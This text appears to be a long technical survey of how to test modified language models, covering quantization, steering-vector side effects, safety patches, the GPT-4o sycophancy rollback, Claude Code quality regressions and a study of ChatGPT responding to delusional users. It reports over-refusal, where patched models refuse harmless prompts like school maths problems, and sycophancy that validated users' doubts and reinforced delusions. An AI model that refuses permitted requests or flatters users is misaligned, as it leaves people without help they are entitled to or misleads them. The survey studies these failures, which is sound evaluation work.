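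To test whether words like "Wait" cause the failures or only show high divergence, Lotfi and colleagues lowered the scores of 50 such words during generation. For the 3-bit AWQ copy, overthinking errors fell from 139 to 58, and at the best setting accuracy rose to 61.2% and average length fell to 12,900 tokens. Penalizing 50 random tokens had almost no effect on length or accuracy across the quantized copies. The hesitation words therefore account for part of the damage, but the 3-bit copy's accuracy remained 24 points below the original's, even with a penalty strength chosen for its accuracy on these benchmarks. The penalty also shortened the original models' reasoning by 6% to 10%, so quantization seems to have amplified a tendency they already had.

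### Testing long outputs

Teacher forcing could have located the divergence at "Wait", but not shown that the copy would write four and a half times as much text or fail to stop. It can also miss the first split when the change is tiny. When Du and colleagues had TinyLlama reread the shared text in a single pass in each format, 25 of the 59 splits disappeared because they depended on rounding errors that had accumulated in the KV cache during token-by-token generation.

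Text matching is too strict because it counts a renamed variable and a wrong answer as the same kind of difference. Deterministic serving removes the mismatches caused by batching, but a harmless modification will still change the text wherever it changes which of two almost equally likely tokens the model picks.

Long outputs therefore call for comparing distributions. The tester generates many answers to each prompt from both models, with the sampling settings and token limit of real use, and a second batch from the original. For every answer, they record four things:

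- the outcome, such as whether the answer is right or the program passes its tests
- the length
- the amount of repetition, for example the share of ten-word sequences that have already appeared in the same answer
- whether the answer reached the token limit without finishing

Testers need to count unfinished answers separately, because leaving them out of the average length removes the worst cases, while including them makes the average depend on the tester's length limit. The full distribution of lengths is also worth examining, because a few answers that run to the limit can raise the average as much as a moderate increase in the length of every answer.

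The second batch from the original shows how often the original disagrees with itself, which is the noise floor. Suppose the original solves a problem in 70% of its attempts. Two of its attempts then disagree 42% of the time (2 × 0.7 × 0.3). If the modified model solves the problem in 65% of attempts, one attempt from each model disagrees 44% of the time. Without the noise floor, that 44% could make the models seem very different. Subtracting the noise floor leaves only 2 points, while comparing the success rates directly shows the full loss of 5 points.

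The effect of noise has to be subtracted from any measure that can't be negative, such as the share of disagreements or the distance between two length distributions, because noise always pushes the measure above zero. A change in average length or success rate can be positive or negative, so noise widens its confidence interval without biasing the estimate.

Changes in rare failures take the most data to detect. If the original fails to finish 1% of its answers and the modified model 2%, a tester needs about 2,300 answers from each model for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That figure assumes the answers are independent. Answers to the same prompt tend to fail together, so 100 answers to each of 23 prompts would provide much less information than one answer to each of 2,300 prompts.

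## Steering vectors and safety patches: side effects on other behaviours and nearby prompts

Unlike a change of number format, a steering vector or safety patch is meant to change what a model does, so testing only whether the outputs differ isn't enough. The tester has to look for unintended changes. These can appear in other behaviours, such as when a model steered to be concise also explains things less well, or on other prompts, such as when a model patched to refuse a harmful request also refuses harmless ones that resemble it.

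### Steering one behaviour and scoring 67

Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, measured how steering one behaviour affects others. They fixed a list of 67 behaviours in advance, ranging from using analogies and asking for clarification to writing secure code and refusing risky requests. For each one they wrote about 50 pairs of prompts, one expressing the behaviour and one suppressing it, and averaged the differences between the activations that the two produced. The average, scaled to length 1, is the steering vector v. A hook then adds it at one layer:

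h′ = h + α · n̄ · v

Here h is the model's activation at that layer, n̄ is the typical length of such activations, and α is the steering strength. At α = 0.02, the hook adds a vector 2% as long as a typical activation at every token of the prompt and the answer. A negative α steers the model away from the behaviour.

The models were Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B. In each model, between 47 and 52 of the vectors reliably changed their target behaviour. Ong and colleagues dropped the other vectors but still measured all 67 behaviours.

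A side effect can only appear on prompts that can elicit it. For example, requests for a bedtime story would not reveal a change in refusals. The study therefore used six sets of 16 prompts: ambiguous requests, coding, questions about a document, emotional support, creative writing, and borderline requests that a model might either answer or refuse.

Steering strength also matters, because any vector will ruin a model's text if it is strong enough. Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, steered Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 behaviours. The intended trait was usually strongest at low to moderate strengths, while coherence and relevance fell steadily as the strength rose. Averaged over all trials, the steered answers scored 44 out of 100 for relevance, compared with about 80 when a prompt asked for the behaviour. Ong and colleagues first found the widest range of strengths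 at which each vector left the text readable, and with a few exceptions stayed within it. Their results therefore describe moderate steering, and stronger steering could do more damage.

Within each range, they used five strengths and generated four answers to each prompt at each strength. This gave 20 answers per prompt for each vector, and about 128,000 answers per model. A judge model, Gemma-4-31B, scored each answer on all 67 behaviours, mostly on a scale of 1 to 4.

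### From scores to side effects

For each prompt, Ong and colleagues fitted a straight line through the 20 scores. Its slope is

slope = Σ (α − ᾱ) · s / Σ (α − ᾱ)²

where s is the judge's score for an answer written at strength α, and ᾱ is the average strength. They averaged the slopes over the 96 prompts and multiplied the result by the width of the range of strengths. Suppose that a vector for conciseness runs from −0.02 to +0.02, and that the score for giving examples falls by 10 points per unit of α. The side effect is then −10 × 0.04, or −0.4 points from one end of the range to the other.

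Repeating this for every vector and every behaviour gives a cross-effect matrix, with a row for each vector and a column for each behaviour. For Gemma-3-4B it has 3,432 entries, leaving out the effect of each vector on its own behaviour. With so many tests, the usual 5% threshold would produce about 170 "side effects" even if there were none. The Benjamini–Hochberg correction deals with this by sorting the p-values from smallest to largest and finding the last one that satisfies

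p ≤ 0.05 × (its rank) / (number of tests)

All entries up to that one count as significant, and on average no more than about 5% of them should be false alarms. In Gemma-3-4B, 1,124 entries passed, so the effective threshold was a p-value of about 0.016.

Across the three models, 33% to 50% of the tested pairs showed a significant effect, or roughly 22 to 33 side effects for each steered behaviour. The median significant effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points. The largest in Gemma-3-4B was over one point, from a vector for clear policy explanations that made the model much more likely to make unrequested suggestions. The number of side effects varied a lot between vectors. In the same model, steering initiative affected 36 other behaviours, and steering the detection of harmful intent affected 9.

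The remaining entries, which the study sets to zero, are not evidence of safety, because the smallest effect it could typically detect was 0.10 to 0.12 points and it didn't test them for equivalence. Each entry is also an average over six different prompt sets. Averaging shrinks an effect that appears only in coding to a sixth of its size, and effects in opposite directions cancel.

As a control, Ong and colleagues steered with a random vector at 7.5 times the usual strength, which changed the scores by only about 0.007 points. This makes it unlikely that the judge reacts to just any disturbance. But the control covered only six entries and one random seed, and it is a weak test because a random vector mostly misses the directions to which a model is sensitive. The control can't show whether a side effect is specific to one vector or would follow from nearly any meaningful vector.

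### One axis behind most of the effects

Much of the effect seems to be shared. A single pattern accounts for about 64% of the variance in all three matrices. It runs from long answers with examples, explanations and unrequested advice to short, punchy ones. Vectors for quite different behaviours also move the model along this axis.

The pattern remained when Ong and colleagues removed the part of each score that answer length could predict, so it does not seem to come only from the judge giving long answers higher marks. They also scored answers from the unsteered models. The strongest pattern in those scores explained only 9% to 10% of the variance, so steering appears to create most of this structure.

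Checking only length and level of detail would catch many side effects but could miss others, because in 43% to 50% of the significant entries, most of the effect remains without the shared pattern. In the two Gemma models, the pattern also accounts for less of the effect on safety behaviours than on other behaviours.

### Why similar vectors can have different effects

Before adding a steering vector, some practitioners check its cosine similarity to other vectors, which is 1 if the two point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. They expect a vector that is nearly perpendicular to the model's refusal direction not to affect refusals.

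Side effects often depend on which of two behaviours is steered, though, so a symmetric measure such as cosine similarity can't fully predict them. Among pairs of behaviours that significantly affected each other, 18% to 26% did so with opposite signs. Most of these opposite-sign pairs held up on retesting, including all 39 in Gemma-3-4B. In that model, steering towards thoroughness increased disclosure of uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty reduced thoroughness. Perhaps a thorough answer has room for caveats, while a model that has said it doesn't know has less to elaborate on.

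Similarity predicts side effects poorly, even on average. Raw cosine similarity explained at most 19% of the variance in the effects of behaviours left out of the fitting, and the best of several refinements reached 23%. Vectors closer to the refusal direction did not raise refusals more. With about 50 vectors per model, an equivalence test (TOST) could not establish that this correlation is practically zero, but the data do rule out the moderate positive correlation that a useful safety check would need.

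### Forecasting side effects without steering

Measuring a full matrix is expensive, so Ong and colleagues tried to predict it from 1,288 to 2,039 ordinary, unsteered answers per model. They trained a probe for each behaviour, a linear formula r that estimates the judge's score from activations at a later layer. They also fitted a matrix W that predicts those later activations from the ones at the layer where steering happens. The forecast is

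predicted effect = (W · v) · r

W maps the push to the later layer, where the probe measures how much the push shifts the behaviour. Because v and r play different roles, the predicted effect of A on B can differ from that of B on A.

For a held-out vector, the forecast's ranking of the side effects had an average correlation of 0.35 to 0.39 with the measured ranking, compared with 0.14 to 0.28 for raw cosine similarity. Measurement noise would limit even a perfect forecast to 0.83 to 0.91. These figures exclude behaviours that the probes couldn't recognise reliably. With all 67 behaviours included, the forecast's correlation drops to between 0.22 and 0.30.

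The main result is that, among the tenth of pairs with the largest predicted effects, the forecast correctly predicted whether the behaviour would increase or decrease in 68% to 78% of cases. Always guessing the more common direction was right in 50% to 58% of cases, but that is a weak baseline. Plain cosine similarity was right in 66% to 75% of its own top tenth, and the difference between it and the forecast was not statistically significant. The forecast's clearer advantage is that it also works for behaviours that have no working steering vector of their own.

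The forecast is less accurate about the size of effects. The top tenth of its predictions contained only about a fifth of the largest measured effects. A cruder method, which lists the behaviours that changed most under other vectors, found more of them. It requires an existing matrix of those changes, which a developer who steers the same model repeatedly will accumulate. The forecast is an easy way to decide which tests to run first, but it is too inaccurate to justify skipping any.

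All of these numbers depend on the judge. A second judge from another model family ranked the answers it re-scored in almost the same order (correlation 0.93). Agreement with people is less certain. One of the researchers rated 20 answers for each of 15 behaviours by correcting ratings drafted by a language model, and the judge's ranking met the study's standard for agreement on only four behaviours. Twenty answers is a small sample, but the columns for the other eleven behaviours may not measure quite what their names suggest.

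Side effects also appear with other judges and methods. Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025), in *SteeringSafety*, tried five steering methods on three models and measured nine areas of behaviour with 18 datasets. All five methods changed areas they weren't aimed at. For example, steering against hallucination shifted some models' political views to the left and others' to the right. In the standard setup, Siu and colleagues had already discarded any vector whose average KL divergence on ordinary instructions, measured at the last token of the prompt, exceeded 0.1 nats, so such a filter evidently lets many side effects through.

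### Refusing harmless requests

Over-refusal, or refusing harmless requests, is the side effect people worry about most with safety patches. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example of a programmer who asks how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a program. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) tests phrases such as "liquidate assets" in a question about venture capital.

A model may refuse harmless prompts for reasons other than alarming words. In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned an uncensored version of Llama 3 to refuse harmful requests, mixing in ordinary harmless instructions. They then had GPT-4o rewrite the harmful training prompts to remove only the bad intent. For example, one became a question about how to retrieve documents from an office filing cabinet legally and securely. The model refused 4% of these harmless prompts before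 the training and 71% after it. When GPT-4o reworded them to be less and less like the originals, refusals fell to 64% and then 45%, still far above the 2% to 3% before training. The model had apparently learned to refuse the harmless parts of the training prompts along with the harmful ones.

Choosing better harmless examples for training reduced refusals of harmless prompts. In one comparison, a model trained with about 22,000 general instructions as the harmless examples refused 96% of the school mathematics problems in GSM8K. When 248 harmless prompts built from the harmful ones were used instead, the model refused 1%. However, this second version complied with more harmful requests (8% instead of 1% on one benchmark) and still refused 59% of a set of harmless questions designed to sound dangerous.

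That example used fine-tuning, but steering carries the same risk. Earlier work had found that a vector that increases refusals makes models refuse everything, so Siu and colleagues didn't test one.

### Testing the neighbourhood of a repaired failure

*PatchBench* (Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues, 2026) tested such vectors, along with methods for applying them more selectively. A patch has nothing to repair when a model already refuses a harmful prompt, so the researchers first collected real failures. They ran 15,314 prompts from public safety benchmarks on eight open models, producing 122,512 answers. WildGuard, a model that classifies answers as safe or unsafe and as refusals or not, narrowed these to 6,380 candidates. A judge model ranked the candidates by harmfulness, and the researchers read the top 200 for each of the eight models and kept 50 for each, giving 400 confirmed failures.

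For each failure, Mistral Large wrote 29 neighbouring prompts:

- 19 harmful variants, such as paraphrases, translations and misspellings, which a repaired model should refuse
- 5 harmless prompts with the same structure, which it should answer
- 5 harmless prompts with the same key words, which it should also answer

If the failure were a request for several ways to build a weapon, with a list of materials, a structural neighbour might be the same request with "birdhouse" in place of "weapon". A word neighbour might be a question about which treaty bans the weapon.

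The correction score is the percentage of the original prompt and its 19 harmful variants that the model refuses. The preservation score is the percentage of the ten harmless neighbours that the model doesn't refuse. A patch that makes the model refuse everything gets 100 for correction and 0 for preservation.

Canesse and colleagues made patches for four of the models with four methods:

- AST adds a refusal vector to every prompt.
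- CAST adds the same vector only if the prompt's activations match a pattern learned from harmful prompts.
- AlphaSteer calculates a separate push for each prompt, designed to be close to zero for harmless ones.
- AdaSteer adds a refusal vector and a second vector that counteracts it, and adjusts the strength of each to the prompt.

Each cell gives the correction score, then the preservation score:

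| | Original model | AlphaSteer | AdaSteer | AST | CAST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3B | 40.1 / 98.6 | 92.5 / 94.2 | 87.9 / 84.4 | 95.6 / 66.8 | 82.5 / 82.4 |
| Mistral 7B | 32.2 / 99.2 | 73.2 / 95.8 | 77.2 / 96.0 | 89.9 / 63.2 | 67.5 / 91.4 |
| Llama 8B | 31.2 / 97.1 | 87.7 / 73.8 | 88.5 / 65.3 | 88.4 / 47.8 | 81.5 / 70.8 |
| Gemma 4B | 18.2 / 98.8 | 65.8 / 94.8 | 87.6 / 86.7 | 87.1 / 28.4 | 58.5 / 76.8 |

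Every patch raised correction a lot but also made the model refuse more harmless nearby prompts. With AST, Gemma refused nearly as many harmless nearby prompts as harmful ones. This is partly by design, since Canesse and colleagues included AST as an unselective control. The selective methods do better, but none does well on Llama, where the best preservation score is 73.8.

The original models had answered all of these source prompts, yet they refused 18% to 40% of the prompts in the harmful group. Without the original models' correction scores, a tester would attribute those refusals to the patch.

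The ranking of the methods may not carry over to other models. On Llama-4-Scout, which has 109 billion parameters, AST preserved 94.5% of the harmless neighbours and AlphaSteer 74.8%, but AlphaSteer had the better correction score. When GPT-4o wrote the neighbouring prompts instead, CAST's preservation scores on Llama and Gemma fell by about ten points, but the order of the methods averaged over the four smaller models stayed the same.

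WildGuard's mistakes can't explain results of this size. Three people labelled 202 answers, and WildGuard agreed with the majority on 92.6%. It missed 11 of the 78 refusals and wrongly labelled 4 of the 124 other answers as refusals. If those rates held for CAST on Llama, the true share of harmless neighbours refused would be about 31% instead of the recorded 29%. The few refusals recorded for the original models could all be errors. The errors may affect all methods equally, as Canesse and colleagues argue, but 202 answers are too few to check this for each method.

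### How MMLU can hold steady

Canesse and colleagues also ran the patched models on MMLU. Each cell below gives the change in the preservation score, then the change in MMLU accuracy, both in points:

| | AlphaSteer | AdaSteer | AST | CAST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3B | −4.4 / −4.9 | −14.2 / −2.5 | −31.8 / −20.8 | −16.2 / −3.4 |
| Mistral 7B | −3.4 / −10.3 | −3.2 / −11.9 | −36.0 / −21.6 | −7.8 / −1.2 |
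| Llama 8B | −23.3 / −2.5 | −31.8 / −5.8 | −49.3 / −6.2 | −26.3 / −0.1 |
| Gemma 4B | −4.0 / −10.2 | −12.1 / −4.0 | −70.4 / −17.2 | −22.0 / −0.5 |

With CAST, Llama's MMLU score fell by 0.07 points, or about ten questions out of 14,042, and the model began to refuse about a quarter of the harmless neighbouring prompts. Gemma's MMLU score fell by half a point and its preservation score by 22 points.

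The way CAST works suggests why. Few exam questions look like harmful requests, so the condition is seldom met. The model therefore answers nearly all of MMLU without the refusal vector, and its score mostly measures the original model. A harmless prompt that shares words or structure with a harmful one is much more likely to meet the condition. MMLU does detect the effects of AST, which adds its vector to every question, but a general exam can reveal less about a more selective patch.

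A tester needs both measures, because a method can also do well on preservation and badly on MMLU. On Mistral, AdaSteer kept nearly all the harmless neighbours but lost 12 points on MMLU. Across the twelve results for the three selective methods, larger losses of preservation tended to go with smaller losses on MMLU (a correlation of −0.6), though twelve results from four models are too few to support a firm conclusion.

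It also helps to test separately on harmless prompts that share a harmful prompt's structure and on those that share its words. On Llama, most of the harmless prompts that AlphaSteer refused shared structure, and few shared words. Testing only with alarming words, as many over-refusal tests do, would have missed most of these refusals. CAST had more trouble with structure on Llama and with words on Gemma.

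### A patch supported by toxicity scores and MMLU

*Patching LLMs Like Software* (Arif, Murugesan and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study, evaluated a patch without this kind of test. It proposed that vendors send customers small safety fixes between major releases. The patch is a sequence of 50 learned vectors that go in front of every prompt, as if they were 50 extra tokens. The vendor trains it to make the model's answers more like those of a safer model. For a 7-billion-parameter model, the patch takes up less than 5 megabytes, compared with 13 gigabytes for the model.

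For the patch against toxic language, the main evidence was the share of provocative prompts that drew at least one toxic answer, and MMLU:

| | Prompts with a toxic answer | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 92.5% → 18.3% | 45.7% → 45.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | 85.8% → 23.3% | 66.0% → 65.9% |
| Aya-23-8B | 88.3% → 1.7% | 49.4% → 44.0% |

The patch produces the large change intended and hardly alters MMLU scores on the two Llama models. Arif and colleagues conclude that it mainly targets safety behaviour in those models, and they acknowledge that performance suffers on Aya. Unlike CAST's vector, this patch is present for every exam question, so a steady score is stronger evidence that it has few side effects. MMLU still doesn't test how the models respond to harmless prompts close to the toxic ones, such as a request to summarise a news report about harassment.

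The gap matters more for a second patch, which teaches models to refuse harmful requests. It cut the share of successful attacks from about 70% to zero on 320 test requests. The check on side effects was perplexity, which measured how fluent the answers were. A model that refused every request in fluent English would pass both tests. The patched models had the same perplexity, to four decimal places, as the safer models they imitated, perhaps because both gave the same stock refusal. These results don't show whether the patch makes models refuse harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones.

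Arif and colleagues did test one side effect, how one patch affects another. With the toxicity patch alone, 43% of prompts drew a toxic answer from Llama-2. When they trained the same patch further to reduce gender bias, while repeating some of the toxicity examples, the figure rose to 58%. It was 83% with two separate patches placed one after the other, and averaging two patches into one brought it back to 100%. A vendor who ships a second patch therefore has to repeat the tests for the first.

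### Planning a test, and what lies outside it

Neighbouring prompts suit an equivalence test because a developer can say how many extra refusals would be tolerable. Suppose the margin is 2 points and 4% of the decisions on harmless neighbours change in either direction. Only an increase in refusals matters, so one of the two tests in TOST is enough. For an 80% chance of passing if the true difference is zero, Singh's formula for compressed models gives (2.487 × 0.2 / 0.02)², or about 620 prompts. PatchBench has about 500 harmless neighbours per model, but they count for fewer than 500 independent prompts because they come in groups of ten around the same failure. Most of the patches in the study would probably fail even with more data, since every patch lost at least 3.2 points of preservation on the neighbours that Mistral Large wrote.

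A model can pass such a test and still have changed, because the preservation score counts only refusals. An answer that is wrong, evasive or half as long as before counts as preserved. The cross-effect matrix would show some of those changes, but only for the behaviours it lists. Longer lists help only with side effects that somebody has thought of, and finding the others takes a search that doesn't start from a list.

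Both studies also score a single answer to a single prompt. In real conversations, earlier answers become part of the input for later ones. The scores in the matrix and in PatchBench would not reflect a patch that caused refusals only after several turns, or a vector whose effect grew as the conversation went on.

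## Product updates and steering over many turns of conversation

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, and four days later it began withdrawing the update. The update had made the model sycophantic, meaning that its answers were aimed at pleasing users even when that did them no good. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes answers that validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged people towards impulsive actions. Most of the company's checks before the release had looked good.

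### What the GPT-4o tests measured

OpenAI's offline evaluations covered mathematics, coding, chat quality, personality and general usefulness. Its safety evaluations dealt mostly with malicious users and high-stakes topics such as suicide. It also ran an A/B test, which compared the reactions of a small group of users given the new version with those of other users. The small group seemed to like the new version. None of the release tests tracked sycophancy. OpenAI researchers were working on related problems such as emotional reliance, but their work wasn't yet part of the release process.

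The A/B test was weaker evidence than it looked. It measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between answers, and usage, and the update had added a training reward based on the same kind of ratings. A model trained to earn users' approval will tend to do well on these measures even if its answers are no better.

That reward was one of several changes, which also affected memory and the freshness of the training data. Each had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI evaluated the combined model before release, but not for sycophancy. The diagnosis is plausible, but OpenAI published no experiment that removed the changes one at a time.

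Before release, some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because users in the A/B test had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision. A vague complaint from an experienced tester can't show what has changed, but it is a good reason to collect the conversations that prompted it and write a new test from them.

In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT evolve over time. A thumbs-up rates a single reply, but someone who asks for reassurance ten times in a row may like all ten replies and still end up worse off.

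OpenAI said it would add sycophancy evaluations to its release process and let behaviour problems block a launch. Monitoring after release can also catch problems. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company withdrew a version of o4-mini in June 2025, less than a week after deploying it, because automated tools had detected a rise in flagged content. The update was meant to improve the length of the model's answers.

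### Three changes to Claude Code

A product can also get worse when nobody has changed the model. Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent, a program that passes a user's request to a Claude model and carries out the file edits and commands that the model asks for. In March and April 2026, users complained for weeks that its quality had dropped. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes:

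| Change | In effect (2026) | Result of testing before release |
|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April | Slightly lower quality, much shorter waits |
| Old reasoning cleared when a user resumes an idle session | 26 March to 10 April | No problem found |
| Instruction to write less | 16 to 20 April | No problem found |

None of the three changes altered the model's weights, as InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) points out, and the API was unaffected. The API tests described earlier could have run every hour during this period without detecting any of them. Users experience the model together with its settings, system prompt and the software that manages its history, so a test of the product has to include all of these.

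The lower reasoning effort reflected a disagreement about how much quality loss was acceptable more than a failure of testing. Anthropic knew that quality would fall slightly and thought the shorter waits were worth it, but users told the company they would rather wait. Users could have raised the setting themselves, but most kept the default.

The second change contained a bug. Claude's reasoning normally stays in the conversation history so that on later turns the model can see why it made earlier edits. Anthropic wanted to clear the older reasoning once, when a user came back after more than an hour, to make resuming the session cheaper. Instead, the program cleared it on every turn for the rest of the session, keeping only the most recent block. Claude became forgetful and repetitive, and made odd tool choices.

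The bug got past code reviews, unit tests, end-to-end tests and daily use by Anthropic's staff. To find it, a tester would have had to leave a session idle for over an hour, resume it and continue for several turns. A conversation without such a break would not have triggered it, however long it ran. An unrelated change to how the program displayed reasoning also hid the bug in most command-line sessions, even when Anthropic's staff tested external versions.

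The third change was an instruction to keep final answers to 100 words unless the task needed more, and to write at most 25 words between tool calls. Several weeks of testing had shown no loss. After the complaints, Anthropic removed lines from the system prompt to measure the effect of each, using a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic doesn't say how many evaluations it ran or how precise the figure is, and with enough evaluations one will show a drop by chance. A chance result is less likely when two models show the same drop, although both may well do badly on the same questions.

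The three changes reached different users at different times, which made the complaints hard to tell apart from ordinary variation in feedback. Anthropic now plans to run a broad set of evaluations for every change to Claude Code's system prompt and to have more of its staff use exactly the version that customers get.

OpenAI made a similar mistake in January 2026. When it shortened GPT-5.2's thinking time in ChatGPT, it unintentionally also lowered the "Extended" option, which users choose for more thorough reasoning. OpenAI reports that it restored the option 25 days later.

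### ChatGPT-5 in August and October 2025

Outside researchers can't see such changes being made, so they have to infer them from behaviour. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) tested how ChatGPT responds to a user who shows signs of delusional or conspiratorial thinking. The reversal within two months mentioned earlier comes from this study.

They ran 56 conversations of 20 turns each: 14 opening messages, each tried with ChatGPT-4o and ChatGPT-5 through both the chat interface and the API. Another model, Kimi K2, played the user. For the chat interface, research assistants copied every message across by hand. Two assistants and GPT-5 then graded each reply for four harmful behaviours, such as reinforcing a delusion, and four helpful ones, such as suggesting outside help. Each instance counted from 1 to 3 depending on its strength. The assistants' average scores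 per turn were:

| | Harmful | Helpful |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o, API | 12.70 | 0.29 |
| ChatGPT-4o, chat interface | 7.40 | 2.39 |
| ChatGPT-5, API | 1.95 | 5.05 |
| ChatGPT-5, chat interface | 2.26 | 3.22 |

OpenAI offers these API models so that researchers can evaluate what ChatGPT users get. But for ChatGPT-4o, the API scored far worse than the chat interface. As with Claude Code, API results may not match the product's behavior, since the chat interface may add a system prompt, filters or other layers.

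The reversal comes from comparing the API results from early October 2025 with a mid-August run by Sam Paech, who created the benchmark that the study builds on. Paech had run 30 such conversations through the API soon after ChatGPT-5's launch, and Kirgis and colleagues used his results for the same 14 opening messages. With GPT-5 as the grader, ChatGPT-5 scored roughly ten times higher for harmful behaviour than for helpful behaviour in August, while in October its score for helpful behaviour was higher by about the same factor. Human graders also scored it higher for helpful behaviour in October, but only by a factor of 2.6, so the size of the reversal depends on the grader.

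The most likely explanation is an update that OpenAI began releasing on 3 October. It was a new version of GPT-5 Instant, ChatGPT's default model, trained to recognise distress and direct people to help. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) compares it with the 15 August version. On prompts involving delusions, psychosis or mania, the share of answers that complied with OpenAI's policy rose from 27% to 93%. OpenAI built this test around cases that its existing models handled badly, so the earlier version did better in ordinary use than its score suggests. Still, the improvement is in the same direction as the reversal, and the API name that the researchers used points to whichever version ChatGPT currently runs. The researchers say only that they ran their tests in early October, so some of the conversations may have taken place before the update.

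Differences between the two test runs are another possible explanation. Different people ran them, and the model playing the user may have changed between runs. ChatGPT-4o is a useful control because its API scores were about the same in both months. A change in the simulated user or the grading should have affected those scores too, unless ChatGPT-4o was already so harmful that its scores could not change much.

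Chance is less likely to explain such a large reversal, but each run had only 14 conversations. Neither run repeated the same openings within a few days to measure the noise floor. The study therefore gives good evidence that behaviour under this API name changed, but only a rough idea of how much.

### Steered models over twenty turns

With open models, researchers can make the change themselves and leave everything else alone. Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, steered Qwen3-8B towards five concepts, such as islands or regulatory terms for medicines, and continued each conversation for 20 turns. The follow-up messages were the same for every method and generic enough to suit any subject. Each method had 30 conversations, and a judge model scored whether each reply expressed the concept and whether it was fluent. The table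 shows the percentage of replies that met each standard, averaged over the first three turns and then the last three:

| | On concept | Fluent | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCS (the study's own method) | 95 → 98 | 98 → 83 | 93 → 80 |
| Linear-AcT | 66 → 59 | 83 → 76 | 52 → 37 |
| CAA | 51 → 50 | 65 → 13 | 36 → 10 |
| RepE | 30 → 34 | 39 → 6 | 15 → 2 |
| Instruction in the system prompt | 91 → 71 | 100 → 100 | 91 → 71 |
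| No steering | 2 → 2 | 100 → 100 | 2 → 2 |

CAA is a steering vector like those in the previous section. CCS starts from a similar vector and filters out directions along which other concepts, such as topic or writing style, also vary.

With CAA, the model expressed the concept as often at the end of the conversation as at the beginning, but its replies collapsed into repetition. A tester who scored only the intended change would have concluded that CAA was stable over 20 turns. With the system prompt instruction, the replies stayed fluent but gradually lost the concept.

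CAA might have lasted longer at a weaker setting, so the collapse doesn't prove that it always fails in long conversations. The researchers had tuned every method on the first reply, and a third of CAA's early replies were already not fluent. Each reply also became part of the input for the next, and the KV cache kept the steered activations from earlier turns, so a strength that is just tolerable in one reply can be too much after twenty.

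CCS's lead over the system prompt at the end, 80% to 71%, is also uncertain. The standard error of that difference is between 6 and 11 points, depending on how similar the late replies within each conversation are.

Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, tested steering as a defence against malicious system prompts. They gave Llama-3.3-70B a system prompt that made it dishonest or dismissive, then steered it back towards honesty or compassion. An unsteered copy of the model played the user. They ran 20 honesty conversations of 5 turns each and 40 compassion conversations of 10 turns each.

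They compared uniform steering, which adds the same vector at every token, with two selective methods that act only when a token's activations fall on the wrong side of a learned boundary. All three restored honesty and compassion throughout the conversations. But uniform steering produced the most repetition in both settings, and its replies became less coherent over the ten turns of the compassion conversations. The better selective method produced the least repetition of the three. In the honesty conversations, it produced about as little as the unsteered model with an honest system prompt.

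Herbster and colleagues measured repetition partly as the share of four-word sequences that had already appeared in an earlier turn. This share tends to rise during any conversation because there is more earlier text to match. Without unsteered conversations for comparison, a tester would attribute the whole increase to steering.

### Evidence that drift levels off

Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025) argue in *Drift No More?* that small differences do not keep growing for as long as a conversation lasts. At each turn, they gave a test model and GPT-4.1 the same conversation history and measured the KL divergence between their next-token distributions. In one task, the models had to keep rewriting a passage as three formal bullet points, while later messages asked for a more conversational style or a personal anecdote. In the other tasks, the models played customers of a shop or an airline.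 The divergence moved up and down but did not keep growing.

To describe this, they fitted a line that predicts the change in divergence from its current level, D:

change by the next turn = a + b · D

If b is negative, divergence tends to fall when it is above the balance point, D = −a/b, and rise when it is below. For Llama-3.1-8B in the rewriting task, a was 29.2 and b was −1.43, so the balance point was 20.4 nats. Dongre and colleagues interpret the negative slopes as a restoring force.

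The slopes are weak evidence for such a force. If the divergence were pure noise around a fixed level, an unusually high value would usually be followed by a lower one, and b would be close to −1. Four of the six fitted slopes lie between −0.96 and −1.25. Even a steadily rising divergence can give a negative slope over eight turns if it is noisy enough. One of the other two slopes, −2.44, doesn't describe a stable balance. The fitted equation multiplies the distance from the balance point by 1 + b at each turn, here −1.44, so the divergence would land on alternating sides of that point and farther from it each time.

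The turn-by-turn measurements are better evidence that the divergence stayed within bounds, at least over these short conversations. Reminding the models of their goal at turns 4 and 7 of the customer conversations reduced the average divergence by 6% to 12%. The judge model's ratings of how well the models kept to their goal rose by about half a point or more on a five-point scale.

These findings are compatible with the steering results. Dongre and colleagues compared ordinary models with another ordinary model, and Xenos and colleagues also found that the unsteered Qwen model stayed fluent to the end. A modified model's behaviour can level off, fade or collapse, depending on the modification and its strength, so the tester has to measure it turn by turn.

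### Fixed messages and simulated users

Comparing two models over many turns requires choosing where the user's messages come from. If the messages are fixed in advance, both models receive the same ones, and they don't have to be generated during the test. But fixed messages don't change with what a model says. If the modified model asks a question, the next message won't take it into account, and a flattering answer can't make the user more demanding or more deluded.

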